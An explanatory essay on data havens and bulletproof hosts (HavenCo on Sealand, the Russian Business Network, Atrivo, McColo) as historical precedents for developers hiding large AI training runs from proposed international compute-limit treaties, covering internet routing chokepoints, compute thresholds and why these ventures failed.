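# Data havens and bulletproof hosting as precedents for hiding AI training offshore

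## Data havens, bulletproof hosts and limits on AI training

A data haven is a place that offers to store or process data beyond the reach of other countries' laws. Bulletproof hosting means renting out servers with a promise to ignore abuse complaints and police requests. The best-known data haven, HavenCo, opened in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime antiaircraft platform in the North Sea whose occupant had declared it a country. The Russian Business Network and McColo, two bulletproof hosts of the 2000s, sold criminals hosting on the ordinary internet without claiming a country of their own.

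These ventures are relevant to AI policy because researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements that would forbid training AI systems above a certain size. A developer who wanted to break such an agreement might build in a country that had not signed it, or hide the computers in one that had. No such treaty has taken effect yet, so the record of havens and bulletproof hosts has to stand in for direct evidence, and people disagree about how well it does.

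### From a warning to a goal

The phrase "data haven" came out of privacy law. In the 1970s governments began to regulate computer files about their citizens, but most of these laws applied only within national borders, so a company could ship its tapes to a country with looser rules. Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, mentions an association of German detective agencies that decided to move its database to Luxembourg. The earliest use of the phrase he could find, in a 1976 American government report, concerned agencies that evaded freedom-of-information law within the United States by leaving records with exempt bodies.

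Two years later Adrian Norman, a British management consultant, published a spoof feasibility study for a business called Project Goldfish, which would store data for clients worldwide with the discretion of a Swiss bank. Norman predicted that small countries would offer data havens modelled on tax havens, so the comparison with offshore finance is almost as old as the phrase "data haven".

Officials had the same worry. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), which accompanied an early data-protection treaty, defined data havens as countries with weaker data-protection laws or none, to which companies might move some or all of their data processing. Some governments had already begun to require a licence for exporting data. The treaty's drafters feared that licences would restrict the free flow of information, so they chose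 a common minimum of rules and let data move freely among the countries that accepted it. A haven can also close because its host country changes the law, without anyone cutting off its network connections. By 1981 Luxembourg, where the detectives had meant to go, was one of seven member states with a general data-protection law.

Novelists then took up the idea. In Bruce Sterling's *Islands in the Net* (1988), Grenada, Singapore and Cyprus store personal data that companies want to keep but are not allowed to. In Neal Stephenson's *Cryptonomicon* (1999), the sultan of a small oil-rich island invites entrepreneurs to build a communications hub free of copyright and other regulation. According to World Wide Words' *Data haven*, Stephenson's book brought the term to a wider public.

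The cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers and libertarians formed in the early 1990s, wanted to build data havens. They believed that strong encryption in private hands would make government limits on speech unenforceable, and they welcomed this. The *Cyphernomicon* (1994), a long compendium of cypherpunk thought by Timothy May, one of the group's leading writers, defends havens as a place to keep records that privacy laws forbade, such as old bankruptcies and terminal illnesses, so that lenders could consult them before making a loan. This is close to what Project Goldfish described, but Project Goldfish was satire and May was serious. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning objected that schemes like May's would bring tax evasion, money laundering and contract killings. Grimmelmann observes that the data haven entered politics as a threat to one individual right, privacy, and became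 a way of defending another, free speech.

In *Re: (eternity) autonomous agents*, May (1998) expected no data haven with an identifiable physical location to survive for long, at least if it accepted every kind of material. When a member of the cypherpunks' mailing list suggested that the government of the Seychelles would protect a paying guest from extradition for some $6 million, he replied that the protection would last only until someone bid higher. He cared about how data was retrieved, since encrypted networks could make the storage location irrelevant. His doubt also applies to AI training, because a large run needs thousands of chips that have to be housed somewhere.

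Bulletproof hosts dropped the data havens' claim to a special legal status. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued jointly with American, British, Australian, Canadian and Dutch agencies, defines such a host as a provider that knowingly markets and leases infrastructure to cybercriminals. The agencies add that these hosts increasingly resell servers they have leased or stolen from legitimate companies, which may not know who the final customer is. Customers of a data haven trust in its jurisdiction, whereas customers of a bulletproof host trust it to stay connected while it breaks the rules, which it can do only if many other companies cooperate or at least fail to notice.

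### How a server reaches the public

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems, each with its own number. Five regional registries assign these numbers, along with blocks of the numerical addresses that identify individual machines. An operator's routers send neighboring networks a route announcement, which tells them to direct traffic for its addresses to that operator, and the neighbors pass the announcement on to their own neighbors. If no neighbor accepts it, nobody outside the network can reach its servers, even if they are running.

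Networks connect through transit or peering. Under transit, a smaller network pays a larger one to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Under peering, two networks exchange traffic directly, often for free, but only traffic to and from each other and their customers. A small host usually buys transit from one or more upstream providers, which may buy it from others. The networks at the top, called Tier 1, reach the whole internet through peering and pay nobody for transit.

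Suppose a man in London opens an offshore casino's website and pays a deposit by card. To find the numerical address behind the casino's domain name, his browser queries a lookup server, which his internet provider usually runs. The provider can refuse to return the address. The registrar, which sold the casino its domain name, and the registry, which keeps the master list for an ending such as ".com", can each suspend the name. Both work under contracts that lead back to ICANN, the nonprofit corporation that coordinates the naming system. *Internet Infrastructure IP Censorship* (Post, 2015) describes how ICANN, which has no law-making power, has used these contracts to impose one procedure for trademark disputes on domain-name holders wherever they live. Even a casino on a sovereign island would be subject to that procedure if it used a ".com" name.

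Once the browser has the address, it sends its request in small packets. These pass through the man's internet provider, one or more transit networks and the casino host's upstream provider before reaching the host. Any of these companies can refuse to carry them. The upstream provider can do the most damage, because refusing the host's traffic or disconnecting it can leave the host with no route at all. In *The Internet As A Source Of Regulatory Arbitrage*, Froomkin (1996) argued that censorship would probably fail, mainly because the network can send packets by many different paths. This describes the middle of the network well, but a small host at the edge with two upstream providers has only two paths, so those two companies can cut it off.

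The site at the far end depends on more suppliers. The host may rent its building and power from a data-center owner, or its machines from a larger host. The address registry can withdraw the host's addresses if the host breaks the registry's terms. A certificate authority vouches for the site's identity, and without its certificate most browsers will show a warning instead of the page. To take the deposit, the casino then needs a payment processor, a card network such as Visa, and an acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on the casino's behalf. If any of these three refuses, the site stays online but has no income.

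Most of these companies cannot target a single piece of content. Protect the Stack, a campaign against content policing by infrastructure firms, points out that Twitter could block one message, while Amazon's hosting arm could cut off only a whole site or account. Networks higher up the chain are even further removed from the offender. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, described a case in which Hurricane Electric, a Tier 1 provider, appeared to be denying part of its service to a direct customer to disrupt Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum several steps further down the chain. Hurricane Electric did not answer EFF's questions, so the details are uncertain. The forum was still online at the time, at one ordinary address and one on the anonymizing network Tor. EFF opposes such interventions on principle, but it agrees with their supporters that Tier 1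 networks are chokepoints, meaning suppliers that an activity needs and that few others can replace.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little as the system processes text or other data. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

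The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or multiplication. For language models there is a handy approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to compute the correction. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text thus takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Inference skips the correction and needs only the first two operations per parameter, or about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token this model reads or writes. A popular model may use more computation for inference than for training, but inference is easy to divide among many machines, while conventional training needs thousands of chips working together on one job for weeks or months.

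A training run also needs fewer suppliers than the casino. It has no visitors, so it does not need a public domain name, a certificate or card payments, and it needs little outside contact once the data are on site. Selling access to the finished model would require most of those suppliers. The run also has needs that the casino does not share, above all large amounts of chips and electricity.

A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which an agreement would forbid or monitor training. Regulators like the measure because computation requires hardware they can count, whereas nobody can tell from a model's design how dangerous it will be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four of them specify limits, the strictest of which is in a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues to prevent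 the premature creation of superintelligence. The others are in Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table is a rough calculation for 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 40 percent of its rated maximum.

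| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licensing or monitoring above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |

The proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand in how much computation they allow. Under the loosest limits, an evader would need an enormous site to finish in a reasonable time. Under the strictest, 10^24 FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in a month. Scher and colleagues would therefore also monitor clusters of more than 16 H100s, a size at which reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about five years. The two looser proposals also cap the speed of computation, at 10^19 FLOP per second for Miotti and colleagues and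 10^20 for Aguirre.

As of December 2026, no treaty that limits the amount of computation used to train AI is in force. Operating an undeclared facility, a computing site that its owner has not reported as an agreement requires, is therefore a hypothetical offense for now.

### Two expectations

Some expect AI to move offshore, as money has. Brian Nussbaum (2023), a security scholar and former intelligence analyst, argued in *Offshore* that if countries begin to regulate AI effectively, companies will exploit the gaps between legal systems as the owners of hidden fortunes do. He imagined a firm that wants to swing a neighboring country's election with machine-written misinformation. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the algorithm from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data center in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Each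 step may be lawful where it happens, and no single regulator sees the whole arrangement.

Nussbaum anticipated the objection that computers are harder to move than money. Merchant ships are huge and easy to track, yet their owners still register them in Panama and Liberia to escape stricter rules on safety, tax and labor. He reasoned that if this works for ships, it should work better for software. He acknowledged that the most effective AI systems of 2023 were large, expensive and controlled by firms with much to lose, but he expected them to shrink and spread. He was writing about AI regulation in general, and his example was the misuse of a model. It is a stretch, though a natural one, to apply his argument to a giant training run that a treaty forbids.

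Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue in *AI regulation* that companies can encourage a permissive government to stay permissive by sharing the gains from evasion with it, as technology firms did when they brought jobs and exports to Ireland. They also cite a precedent that looks rather like AI training. Google scanned books in the United States, where it could claim fair use, and then showed snippets to readers in Europe without incurring European copyright liability for the scanning. But the article also says that evasion is less attractive when a business depends on large physical assets that a state can seize, that governments can extend their laws to conduct abroad, and that firms seem to evade relatively rarely even when their products are digital.

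The opposing view is that havens fail because they depend on outside suppliers. In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu attributed HavenCo's decline to governments' power over intermediaries, especially banks. Jonathan Zittrain, another scholar of internet law, emphasized internet service providers and noted that a haven's customers remain subject to the law where they live. Ryan Lackey, one of HavenCo's founders, similarly concluded that sovereignty was worth little without banks and other commercial support. Grimmelmann considers this account correct but incomplete, because HavenCo also had trouble with its own host.

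The equivalent argument for AI starts from hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten point to a supply chain in which one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory used with those chips. A government willing to host a forbidden data center might still be unable to get the chips to fill it.

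Offshore finance also depends on outsiders, so that dependence alone cannot settle the matter. A shell company needs a bank that will deal with it, and enough banks have done so to sustain the business for decades. The two camps disagree about how quickly an evader can replace a supplier that refuses to serve it, and how long a host government will resist pressure once the evader becomes an embarrassment. The time lost in moving also matters. A spammer whose server is shut down may lose only two days' trade before resuming elsewhere. An AI developer can save a half-trained model and carry it away on a few disks, but must then find several thousand more chips to finish training it.

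## HavenCo on Sealand: what the archives and founders' accounts show

### Pirate radio and the platform

The platform that became Sealand first attracted people who wanted to broadcast to Britain from outside British law. In the mid-1960s the BBC had a legal monopoly on radio and played little pop music. Entrepreneurs sold advertising on stations they ran from ships and abandoned wartime forts, hoping to stay beyond the three-mile limit of British waters. Radio London, one of the best-known stations, grossed an estimated £1 million or more from advertisers in 1966.

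Roy Bates, a former army major, opened a radio station in 1965 on Knock John, a fort in the Thames estuary. The fort stood about a mile and a half from the coast, close enough for the broadcasting law to apply, and in November 1966 magistrates fined him £100 for breaking it. That Christmas he moved to another fort, Roughs Tower, seven miles out, and evicted two employees of a rival station, Radio Caroline.

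Parliament then targeted the stations' support on land with the Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act, which came into force on August 14, 1967. According to Grimmelmann, whose history of Sealand draws on British government files, the act forbade British citizens to take part in broadcasts from the high seas, barred anyone in the United Kingdom from assisting them, and banned advertising on them. Most of the stations soon went off the air. But the act did not cover a station that foreigners ran and supplied entirely from abroad, and Radio Caroline kept broadcasting from ships for another two decades.

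Officials worried that Roughs Tower would become a base for a foreign-supplied radio station, and the minister responsible for radio wanted it destroyed. In August 1967 the government offered Bates £5,000 to leave, with marines ready to occupy the fort once he left. He asked for £90,000, and his people stayed on the fort. On September 2 he declared it an independent principality. Early the next year customs officers refused to let his supply boat leave harbor because it lacked a certificate of seaworthiness. Bates and his wife told the newspapers that their children were marooned at sea, and Customs quietly gave way. Everything on the platform had to come by sea, so the government could put pressure on Bates by stopping the boat, but it disliked the publicity this brought.

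Sealand's supporters still cite a court ruling from October 1968. That May, Bates's son Michael had fired a pistol across the bow of a ship servicing a nearby buoy, and prosecutors charged father and son under the Firearms Act. The judge, Mr. Justice Chapman, found that he had no jurisdiction. The admiralty courts' old powers covered British ships and waters within three miles of the shore, and Roughs Tower was neither a ship nor within those waters. Parliament could also make laws for British subjects anywhere, as it had for murder, bigamy and treason, but the judge concluded that it had not meant the Firearms Act to apply abroad. The ruling therefore concerned the reach of one statute and did not recognize Sealand as a country. Parliament could have reversed its effect with a short law, and government lawyers drafted one. Officials shelved it after a meeting that November, reasoning that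 Bates was doing no actual harm and that evicting him did not justify force or special legislation.

On October 1, 1987, Britain extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve, which put Sealand's platform inside them. Sealand replied that it was already a sovereign state and that the change did not affect it. When HavenCo opened in 2000, a spokesman for the British tax authority told a reporter that Sealand was under British jurisdiction for tax purposes.

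Foreign authorities also gave Sealand's claims little weight. In 1977 some German associates of Bates hoped to turn the platform into a tax haven. They relied on the tax treaty between Britain and West Germany. If Germany treated the platform as British and Britain collected no tax there, the income would go untaxed. German officials answered that the platform lay outside British waters, so German taxes applied. The next year an administrative court in Cologne ruled that Sealand was not a state, in part because an artificial platform was not territory. In 1988 Allan Weiner, an American radio pirate, registered his ship in Sealand and began broadcasting off Long Island. The US government obtained and served a restraining order within three days.

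### Who tells the story

Grimmelmann's account of Sealand's early years is well documented. *And We Are Live at the University of Illinois Law Review*, a post on his blog, The Laboratorium, mentions several thousand pages from the National Archives, which were most useful on 1967, 1968 and an attempted coup on the platform in 1978. Files like these are good evidence of why officials left Bates alone, because the officials were writing for each other. But the files date from decades before HavenCo, so they cannot show whether anyone in government later discussed the company or privately pressured its suppliers.

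Grimmelmann also had HavenCo's business plan, financial projections and articles of incorporation. These documents show what the founders promised investors and which risks they had considered, but not what the company later built.

The main witness is Ryan Lackey, the founder who ran the technical side and lived on the platform. In August 2003, after leaving, he spoke at Defcon, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. In *HavenCo*, his slides for the talk, Lackey (2003) claimed that the company owed him $220,000 and blamed Sealand's ruling family and their advisor for much of what had gone wrong. He was also promoting a successor, Metacolo, that would spread its servers over nine data centers, so he had both money and reputation at stake. His admissions are easier to believe than his accusations because they embarrassed him as well. He conceded that visiting reporters had heard that racks filled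 a tower when it held a few obsolete computers that were switched off, that the company had lost or mishandled most of its early inquiries, and that he had relied too much on trust.

Lackey's later statements are easier to believe than his earlier ones. In July 2002, he and Avi Freedman, an investor, spoke at a New York hacker conference. The program, preserved in InfoconDB's *The Ultimate Co-location Site* (2002), described HavenCo as "fully operational". Lackey later said that the company was stagnating by then and that he was planning to leave.

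Michael Bates, who became Sealand's prince regent in 1999, has left a much smaller record. Grimmelmann cites a single e-mail from him about the break with Lackey, sent to the journalist Nate Anderson in October 2011, almost nine years later.

### The plan and the result

Lackey met Sean Hastings, an American programmer, at a 1998 cryptography conference in Anguilla, where Hastings was living. Both wanted to build a data haven. Hastings had already tried in Anguilla but was disappointed, because pornography and gambling were illegal there and a court could order a company to close. They considered Pacific islands and even building their own land on a shallow bank off California before settling on Sealand, which they knew from a book called *How to Start Your Own Country*. Their corporate documents treated Sealand as a stopgap. Grimmelmann's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V*, a post on the legal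 blog The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that they expected encryption to become universal eventually, making a server's physical location hardly matter.

HavenCo offered colocation, which means housing customers' servers for rent. Unusually, it also promised to resist outsiders. Pinsent Masons' *World's first data haven on the rocks* describes the intended customers as people who wanted to avoid Britain's data-protection rules and the interception powers in its 2000 surveillance law. HavenCo banned spam, hacking and child pornography but would host almost anything else. If someone attacked the platform, the staff would switch off the machines, perhaps destroy them, and refund the owners.

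In another post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2011), Grimmelmann points out that destroying a server as a last resort protects a secret but does not help a customer whose only copy of the data was on it. A government that wants the material offline still gets its way. Destroying the machines would likewise stop a forbidden AI training run as surely as seizing them would.

The table sets the founders' projections and publicity beside the results that Lackey and Grimmelmann report.

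| | Planned or advertised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $65 million in revenue by the end of the third year | Roughly break-even on cash costs in summer 2001, with salaries unpaid |
| Customers | Mainly companies seeking storage safe from subpoenas | About ten, mostly gambling sites |
| Staff | 19 employees after one year | Usually one or two people on the platform |
| Servers | Nitrogen-filled rooms inside the tower | Five mostly empty racks |
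| Guards | Four on duty at all times, with heavy machine guns | Some paid security staff, but no such machine guns |
| Network | Redundant links to several countries, with satellite backup | A 128 kbit/s satellite terminal at first, then radio from the English coast |

A shorter summary of the plan forecast $25 million in profit in the third year, and the founders hoped for a stock-market launch that would value HavenCo at $500 million. They told investors that if all else failed, they could accept British law and run an ordinary British colocation business. In the plan, they called a breach of contract by their hosts, the Bateses, unlikely, because "once we will have taken occupation of his island, we will control Sealand".

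HavenCo launched in 2000 without a high-capacity circuit because Winstar, a telecommunications company, failed to deliver one in time. It relied instead on one consumer-grade satellite terminal that carried 128 kbit/s, so sending the contents of a CD would take more than eleven hours. The company kept this quiet and stalled customers. It did not get a better link until January 2001, when four leased circuits with a combined capacity of about 8 Mbit/s connected a London data center to an office building on the shore at Felixstowe. A Wi-Fi radio link covered the last stretch over the sea.

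Then Winstar went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, and Sealand lost its main connection for more than two months. HavenCo restored some service by satellite within a week, but the link had a delay of more than half a second and very little capacity. Many customers left. Lackey also blamed a telecommunications expert who had begun advising Roy Bates. Lackey said the expert made the outage worse, replaced a working radio link with an expensive one and removed the backups. After that, some outages lasted three or four days. By 2003, Lackey estimated that 2 Mbit/s of junk traffic would be enough to shut the company down.

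Even when the link worked, the service was hard to sell. The cheapest hosting plan on HavenCo's 2001 price list cost $750 a month, and Lackey estimated that colocation on Sealand cost about ten times as much as on land. One customer ran an exchange for options on human organs, but nobody had ever traded an organ on it. The Tibetan government in exile, the only client whose name HavenCo confirmed publicly, later moved to a hosting company in Arkansas, where American free-speech law protected it well enough.

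Lackey kept the company going by living on the platform, paying no salaries and running up personal debt. Hastings and his wife Jo, also a founder, had left by the end of the first summer. Lackey later said it was "a marketing stretch" to tell the press in 2002 that HavenCo had been profitable since 2001.

### How the venture ended

HavenCo's original contract with Sealand was based on an expectation of quick profits and required large cash payments on a fixed schedule, which the company could not make. Michael Bates, who was both HavenCo's chief executive and Sealand's regent, did not insist on payment, so the two sides carried on under a gentlemen's agreement. This suited Lackey while relations were good, but it left HavenCo in breach of the only contract that entitled it to be on Sealand.

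Relations worsened after autumn 2001, when the new advisor arrived. His job was to win Sealand recognition from international agencies, and he thought HavenCo gave it a bad name. In response, Lackey started new services without telling the Bateses, including a remailer that forwarded e-mail anonymously, and often advised customers not to explain exactly what they were doing.

In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur named Alex Tan proposed to stream films from Sealand. His previous website had shown films without permission until the movie industry shut it down. This time he would buy DVDs and let only one customer at a time watch each disc. An American court had already held that a similar service for music infringed copyright. After an advisor warned of bad publicity, the Bateses turned Tan down. According to Grimmelmann, they feared that the United States would put pressure on Britain, which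 would then put pressure on Sealand. Lackey asked whether they believed in their own legal status if they were so worried about publicity, and he decided to leave gradually.

In November 2002 the advisor demanded that his girlfriend, who lived in Britain, handle customers' mail and billing. Lackey refused because he thought it would compromise their confidentiality. Later that month he learned that Sealand wanted to take over the company. The two sides agreed that Sealand would run HavenCo, issue the shares that investors and employees had never received, and repay the debts, while Lackey would stay on as a reseller. He flew back and handed over the administrative passwords. By his account, Sealand broke the agreement within five days. It refused to let him resell its services, claimed that he had agreed not to compete, and kept personal servers that he had left on the platform under the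 deal. He called the company "effectively 'nationalized'". HavenCo told a reporter that he had no valid visa to return.

Bates disputes this. He told Anderson that he too had put a great deal of time and effort into HavenCo and had received almost nothing. He said he had lost trust in Lackey because of Lackey's secrecy, and that he wanted to protect Sealand's reputation as a responsible member of the international community. Lackey's own slides support the claim of secrecy. They also confirm that HavenCo had stopped making the payments it owed Sealand, and that Lackey agreed to a takeover before he objected to how it was carried out. There is no equally strong evidence for either man's version of the five days that followed. A copy of the agreement and the company's accounts might show which version is right. A court could have examined both, but Lackey saw little point in suing a company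 without assets.

Under its new management, HavenCo became steadily more respectable. A spokesman said in 2003 that it forbade anything contrary to international law or to "international custom and practice". Hastings suggested that the attacks of September 11, 2001 had changed Sealand's attitude. Grimmelmann doubts it, because Roy Bates had told an American radio interviewer the month before the attacks, "We wouldn't do anything which was anti-British".

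By 2006 HavenCo was operating from servers in London, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part II* (2011). That June, a fire badly damaged the platform. A Royal Air Force helicopter took the only man aboard to hospital, and the rescue services did not bill Sealand. The terms HavenCo published in 2007 banned copyright infringement, libel and any pornography illegal in the European Union. Its website went offline in 2008.

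### Why it failed

No government ordered anyone to cut HavenCo's links, as far as the evidence shows. The archives cannot rule out that a government privately pressured a supplier, but Lackey would have had every reason to say so. He was a libertarian who had built the company to resist governments, and government pressure would have been a more flattering explanation than lost sales inquiries. In his slides, he blames a bankrupt supplier, disorganization, missing payment services and his hosts. Grimmelmann concluded on The Volokh Conspiracy that national governments "never had to lift a finger". HavenCo is therefore poor evidence of how well a haven would survive a deliberate attempt to disconnect it.

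Goldsmith and Wu's explanation, that governments control intermediaries and especially banks, fits part of the record. HavenCo had no way to process payments for its customers. A new casino generally had to incorporate in another country to get a bank account, and then rarely came back to rent a server on Sealand. Lackey said this crippled new business. His account shows that a haven needs banks, but not that a government pressured banks to avoid HavenCo. The United States did later pressure the companies that handled payments for online gambling.

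Zittrain made one point about internet providers and another about customers. The Winstar episode shows how badly a haven can suffer when its provider stops serving it. But Winstar stopped because it ran out of money, and there is no sign that any provider objected to what HavenCo hosted.

His point about customers explains more, because it concerns a flaw in the product itself. HavenCo imagined a company keeping its e-mail on Sealand and telling a court at home that it had nothing to hand over. But a judge can order the company to produce the e-mail without reaching the server, since the company controls the e-mail, and can punish the managers if they refuse. American courts were already doing this with money. In a 1999 case, the operators of a fraudulent investment scheme had put funds in an offshore trust whose terms removed them as trustees if a court ordered them to bring the money back.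 The court found that they still controlled the trust and held them in contempt.

Something similar later happened to one of HavenCo's own customers, a company that sold unauthorized software to speed up IBM minicomputers. Its owners had been happy with the service on Sealand, but IBM sued, and they settled in 2005. A company could escape this risk only by moving its people and business offshore along with its data, and Sealand had no room for them. An AI developer would face the same problem if its staff, owners or paying users lived in countries that had joined a treaty, because they could be prosecuted at home wherever the chips were.

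Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law to protect it. It had chosen Sealand because Sealand regulated almost nothing, but Sealand also had no independent court to stop its ruler from taking the business. Under Sealand's first constitution, a tribunal could only give the sovereign an opinion, which he could choose whether to enforce. HavenCo could not easily turn to a British court either. To win there, it would have had to persuade the judge that British law applied to Sealand, which would have destroyed the claim its business was built on. Lackey gave this as another reason not to sue.

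This explains how HavenCo changed hands better than it explains why the company was so weak by then. Even if its host had kept every promise, HavenCo would still have had only about ten customers and charged far above the market rate. Most potential customers had cheaper choices. They could obey the law, move to a country where their activity was legal, or break the law at home, as millions of people did when they shared music through Napster. Professional criminals could rent a server with a stolen credit card. Grimmelmann himself thinks that any one of several causes might have been enough to make HavenCo fail. Most likely, weak demand and poor network connections had ruined its finances by 2002, and the quarrel with the Bateses then determined who kept what was left.

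The Bateses' refusal of the film service supports both theories. Grimmelmann can cite it as an example of a host changing the rules at will, and Goldsmith and Wu can cite it as an example of government power, because the Bateses expected the United States to press them through Britain and gave way before anyone did. The second explanation may matter more for AI. A country that depends on a powerful neighbor might turn away a forbidden training run without being threatened, while one that expected no consequences might accept it.

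An AI developer that had moved in would be vulnerable to its host much as HavenCo was, with far more to lose. Lackey left behind a few servers and an unpaid debt. The developer would have thousands of scarce chips in a place where the host government could raise the price of staying, demand a copy of the model or take over the site. It could hardly ask a court in a treaty country to recover the chips after moving them to escape the treaty. HavenCo had only a few racks, so its experience doesn't show whether a platform or ship could power so many chips, but the legal problem would be the same on land.

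A host with reliable courts would be safer. Grimmelmann's example is Iceland, which set out in 2010 to give journalists unusually strong legal protection and has political institutions that could make the promise credible. But such a country usually has trade and alliances that other governments can threaten. The fictional sultanate in *Cryptonomicon* has both settled institutions and enough oil to defy its neighbors, a combination few real countries could offer a developer. A large state that trained the model itself would not depend on a host, so this weakness applies to private developers and to governments that rent computing power abroad.

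## Cut off by their networks: the Russian Business Network, Atrivo and McColo

HavenCo never faced a deliberate attempt to disconnect it, but Atrivo and McColo, two bulletproof hosts in California, both did in the autumn of 2008. The Russian Business Network may have faced one a year earlier. Their customers were responsible for so much of the world's junk e-mail that filtering companies could measure the change when the hosts went offline.

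### How a disconnection works

Disconnections tend to start with outside security researchers, who run captured malware on a test machine and note which addresses it contacts. They look up which autonomous system announces those addresses and complain to the host that runs it. If the host does nothing, or moves the customer to a new address and reports the problem solved, the researchers show their evidence to its upstream providers.

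An upstream provider can disconnect a host within minutes by no longer passing on its route announcements. This takes little effort because nobody has to enter the building, but it is also easy to undo. Any other network that agrees to carry the host can bring the same machines back online at the same addresses.

Once cut off, the host looks for new transit, and its customers look for a new host. Someone who runs a fraudulent website can copy it to another server and point the domain name there. The operator of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, has more trouble. The hijacked machines get their instructions from a command-and-control server, and if they have only its old address, they cannot find it after it moves. The operator then needs either a fallback already built into the software or a brief reconnection to send out the new address. Without either, the operator has to infect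 new machines.

### The Russian Business Network

The Russian Business Network operated from St. Petersburg and hosted sites dealing in child pornography, spam and identity theft. At about 7 p.m. Pacific time on November 6, 2007, researchers at the security company Trend Micro noticed that blocks of its addresses had vanished from the internet, according to Dark Reading's *Russian Business Network Disappears* (2007). Vaas (2007) reported in *RBN Gang Moves, Sets Up Shop in China* that very similar activity soon appeared on newly registered Chinese and Taiwanese addresses. By November 8 the Chinese base had gone offline too.

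The move to China may have happened only on paper. Spamhaus, which tracks spammers and publishes blocklists, reported in *RBN as Chinese as Caviar & Borscht* (2007) that the new address ranges carried Chinese company names but connected to the same upstream network as the old ones. The European address registry had issued the new ranges, and it insisted that it had followed its rules. Matthew Richard of iDefense, a security-intelligence firm, said in iTnews' *Russian Business Network disappears again* that the host had once done something similar to make a network appear to be in Panama.

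It is unclear who took the network down. Richard doubted that its owners had closed the Chinese base themselves, because customers were using it the evening before and the company stood to lose money. Others suspected the upstream providers, but they were guessing, and the owners might have accepted a few days' losses to escape bad publicity. Virus Bulletin's *Russian Business Network leaves Russia* (2007) traced many of the former customers to China and others to Turkey and Taiwan, though Spamhaus's discovery casts some doubt on the move to China. The case is good evidence that customers can move within days, but weak evidence about disconnection, because the upstream providers may not have cut the network off.

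### Atrivo

Atrivo, also known as Intercage, was based in Concord, California. Its story is clearer because network operators discussed it on a public mailing list as it happened. Renesys, a company that monitors internet routing, found that Atrivo had used ten upstream providers in a year, most of them briefly. Its analysis, published on CircleID as *Internet Vigilantism*, compared the pursuit of Atrivo to whack-a-mole.

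On September 12, 2008, Sachs (2008) told the operators' list that Atrivo had found another "willing partner", a small company called Pacific Internet Exchange. Another member suggested that a colleague have a little chat with the newcomer. Pacific Internet Exchange disconnected Atrivo on the evening of September 20. Emil Kacperski, who ran Atrivo, wrote in *Atrivo/Intercage* (Kacperski, 2008) that he believed NTT, a much larger carrier, had put heavy pressure on Pacific Internet Exchange. He also wrote that NTT's security officer had declined to deal with him because NTT's contract was with the smaller company. Kacperski had a strong motive to blame someone, but his suspicion is plausible because a small upstream provider needs transit too and can lose it by keeping a bad customer.

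Members of the list saw Atrivo's last routes disappear at about 2:25 a.m. Eastern time on September 21. The security researcher Paul Ferguson warned them not to celebrate. Ferguson (2008, in *Atrivo/Intercage*) pointed out that many of Atrivo's address blocks had already moved to other networks, and compared this to the aftermath of the Russian Business Network's disappearance. One of those networks, Cernel, had a single upstream provider, the carrier Tiscali. On the afternoon of September 22, Morrow (2008, in *Atrivo/Intercage*) noticed that Atrivo itself was back online through a company called UnitedLayer. It had been unreachable for at most 39 hours.

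UnitedLayer kept Atrivo online only briefly. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* dates Atrivo's final shutdown to October 2008. By then many of its customers had found other hosts, and investigators told Spamhaus that a large share of the command-and-control servers at McColo had previously been at Atrivo.

### McColo

McColo kept its servers in a 30-story office tower in San Jose, but Spamhaus said the people who controlled the company were in Moscow. Like other customers, criminals abroad liked American hosting because it was fast, cheap and reliable. McColo's customers mostly used its servers to direct hundreds of thousands of infected home and office computers, which sent the spam. Security companies linked McColo to some of the world's largest botnets, including Srizbi, Rustock, Mega-D and Cutwail.

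Brian Krebs, a reporter at *The Washington Post*, spent four months gathering evidence about McColo from security companies. On November 10, 2008, he sent it to the providers that handled more than 90 percent of McColo's internet connection, according to an extract from his report in *McColo* (2008), a thread on the operators' list. The two main providers were Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the carrier later involved in the Kiwi Farms dispute. Both withdrew their service, and McColo went offline at about 1:30 p.m. Pacific time on November 11.

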